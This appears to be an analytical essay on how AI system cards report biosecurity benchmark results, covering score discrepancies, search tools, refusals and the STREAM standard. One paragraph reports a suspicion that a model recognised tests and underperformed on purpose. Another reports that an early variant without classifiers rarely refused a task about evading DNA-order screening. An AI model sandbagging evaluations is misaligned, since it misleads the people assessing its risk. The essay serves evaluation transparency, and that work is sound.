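On the VCT, OpenAI's own tests gave scores within a few points of these, with 55.5% for Sol and 55.8% for Astra, or about 60% for Astra with refusals left out. It is reassuring that two organisations got similar results separately on the same questions. The agreement also suggests that whatever tools each used made little difference on this test, though differences in set-up could have cancelled out.

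The scores in the Sol column are slightly favorable to the model because OpenAI took them from the "strongest reported configurations", meaning the better of the release candidate and the version without refusals. The Astra card lists Sol at 66.5% on HPCT and 67.6% on World-Class Biology. Sol leads Astra on HPCT by two and a half points using one card's figure and by about half a point using the other's.

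GPT-5.5's two scores on World-Class Biology are harder to reconcile. SecureBio measured 53.2% in April, but the GPT-5.6 card gives 59.7%. SecureBio's summary of the Sol tests agrees with the later figure, since it puts Sol about nine points ahead of GPT-5.5. Refusals don't fully explain the gap. GPT-5.5 refused 4.9% of the questions, so counting every refusal as correct would raise the April score only to about 58%. Search alone probably doesn't explain it either, if it helped GPT-5.5 no more than it helped Astra. SecureBio's April tests used pre-release versions, and the model may have improved before launch. The grading or the questions may also have changed.

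The discrepancy matters because it is larger than most of the effects people want to measure. Astra is six points better than GPT-5.5 by the April figure but no better by the later one.

SecureBio states its test conditions clearly for agent tasks. In its GPT-5.5 report, it names the scaffold, says models had Python and a command line, and lists the tools for each step of the protein-design test, including which steps had web search. For the question sets, it gives the reasoning setting, the minimum number of runs and the refusal rate, but doesn't say whether the model had search. Infobae's account of the correction suggests that search was normally off.

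Stating that the tasks were the same can be just as useful. On ReproBAIT, where agents rebuild published biology software, the Astra card reports that Astra's helpful-only version scored 83% and Sol scored 69% on the same six tasks, a difference of 14 points. Without that Sol score, a reader could compare Astra's 83% with the 82% given for Sol in SecureBio's summary and conclude that there had been almost no progress.

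In a statement of principles published after the Sol report, SecureBio promises to disclose which scaffolds, tools and settings it used for every test, which version of the model it had and for how long, and to publish corrections. Under another of its rules, SecureBio tries to test each model as close to its deployed form as possible, including its tools, which may make comparisons harder. Products gain tools over time, so a newer model may have search when an older one didn't, which is what went wrong with Astra. Testing models as deployed is sensible for judging the risk of a release, but comparing them over time also requires a fixed set-up.

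### GPT-6.2

OpenAI's newest card covers GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, which came out in November 2026 and are again rated High in biology. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) reports that the biology section takes up about 16 pages and includes several new tests. In one, Bio-Probe, the model reads about an experiment and estimates the probability that it will support a hypothesis. The 21 experimental results come from seven academics who have not published them, so the model can't find the answers by browsing. It could still find related work, so a reader would want to know whether search was on.

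The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, notes that scores on the tests for the High level fell slightly, while an outside tester, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. He suspects that the model recognised the tests and did less than its best. This is possible, and OpenAI reported more signs that the model knew when it was being tested. But refusals are worth checking first, because shortly before release OpenAI adjusted which high-risk requests the models refuse. A few more refusals, or a change in tools, would produce the same slight fall. Telling these explanations apart requires the details that the two earlier cards left out.

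Settings can change a great deal within a single round of testing. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes several variants of GPT-6.2 Astra that share an underlying model but have different safeguards. With the outer safety classifiers off, an early variant rarely refused a task about getting past DNA-order screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every time. A score for "GPT-6.2 Astra" on that task would therefore be hard to interpret without the variant and the date.

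Even after release, one name can refer to more than one model. In August 2026, OpenAI released a new GPT-5.6 Sol for ChatGPT while Codex kept using the July version, and OpenAI distinguishes the two by month in the system card.

### The STREAM standard

STREAM, a standard for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks in system cards, lists what outsiders need to know to judge a result. Its 28 criteria cover the threat a test relates to, how the test was built and graded, elicitation, the model's performance, the human or other baseline, and how the developer interprets the results. Three criteria apply directly to tools. Under them, a card should give the exact version of the model, describe the elicitation techniques "in sufficient detail", and report results from ablations or alternative test conditions. An ablation repeats the test with one component removed, such as the browser.

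Reed and colleagues applied the standard to the cards for o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two of them scored the card separately, and then all three settled any disagreements. They also sent the results to the companies for comment. Of the 23 criteria in their summary, eight were fully met by at least one card, and another eight were partly met at best. No card met the other seven, which included full details of elicitation, an example question, and a statement of what evidence would prove the developer's conclusion wrong.

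Each system card omitted many details about even its best-documented test. OpenAI's account of ProtocolQA at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria. The account of Anthropic's best-documented test met 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's met 5 of 19.

Reed and colleagues show their verdicts on alternative test conditions as coloured cells in a chart. The o3 card's report of how browsing changed scores on the tacit-knowledge set is relevant to this criterion. A card could also satisfy the criterion without mentioning search. The Astra card, for example, reports some results for both the released model and a helpful-only version, which is also an alternative condition. STREAM would be more useful for this purpose if the criterion named search, code and refusals.

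The review has other limits. All three cards came out before STREAM, so the review can't show whether the standard has changed anyone's practice. One of the reviewers was also STREAM's lead author. Some other companies had published too little to compare, so Reed and colleagues chose companies that were already among the most open, which means the typical card in 2025 was probably worse than these three.

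Google DeepMind had compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so Reed and colleagues added human expert scores to its chart. Gemini appeared to beat the experts on three of the six tests and roughly match them on the others. But the VCT comparison had the same problem Reed and colleagues were describing, because the experts had taken the harder multi-select format and Gemini had taken the single-select one. Reed and colleagues disclose this in the caption, but they had no matching human score to use instead.

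### Reasons for leaving details out

Reed and colleagues discuss why a developer might hold back details of its tests. The most obvious reason is security, since a sample question about biological weapons could itself be hazardous. They reply that a company can remove the dangerous part and publish the rest, as OpenAI has done with some questions. STREAM also allows a redaction if a third party confirms the missing information. SecureBio similarly withholds hazardous material and says whether the omission affects its conclusions, but it doesn't let developers remove unfavourable results.

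Lack of time is a better excuse. SecureBio had the pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 for eight days. It had 18 days between first access to GPT-6.2 Astra and its final report, and the updated variants arrived partway through. Running every question set again with search off takes computing and staff time that such a team may not have. Reed and colleagues reply that rushed testing is a reason to publish more, because outside readers can catch mistakes that a hurried team misses. They also point out that some missing details, such as the number of questions, are already in a benchmark's original paper and only need copying.

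The third worry is contamination, but Reed and colleagues think publishing one example would do little damage and tell readers a lot about what a private test measures.

None of these reasons explains why a system card doesn't say whether search was on. Running a test both with and without search takes extra work, and a developer could reasonably decline to do that for every test. But stating which condition it ran takes almost no time, and would neither help anyone build a weapon nor reveal a benchmark answer.

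Question-by-question results would let outsiders properly calculate the error on a tool effect, but they are harder to ask for. SecureBio deliberately releases only overall scores, so that developers can't see which tasks their models fail and train for them. A tester could instead run each question once with search and once without, and report how many answers went from wrong to right with search and how many went from right to wrong. Those two counts are enough to calculate the paired standard error, and they don't identify any question.
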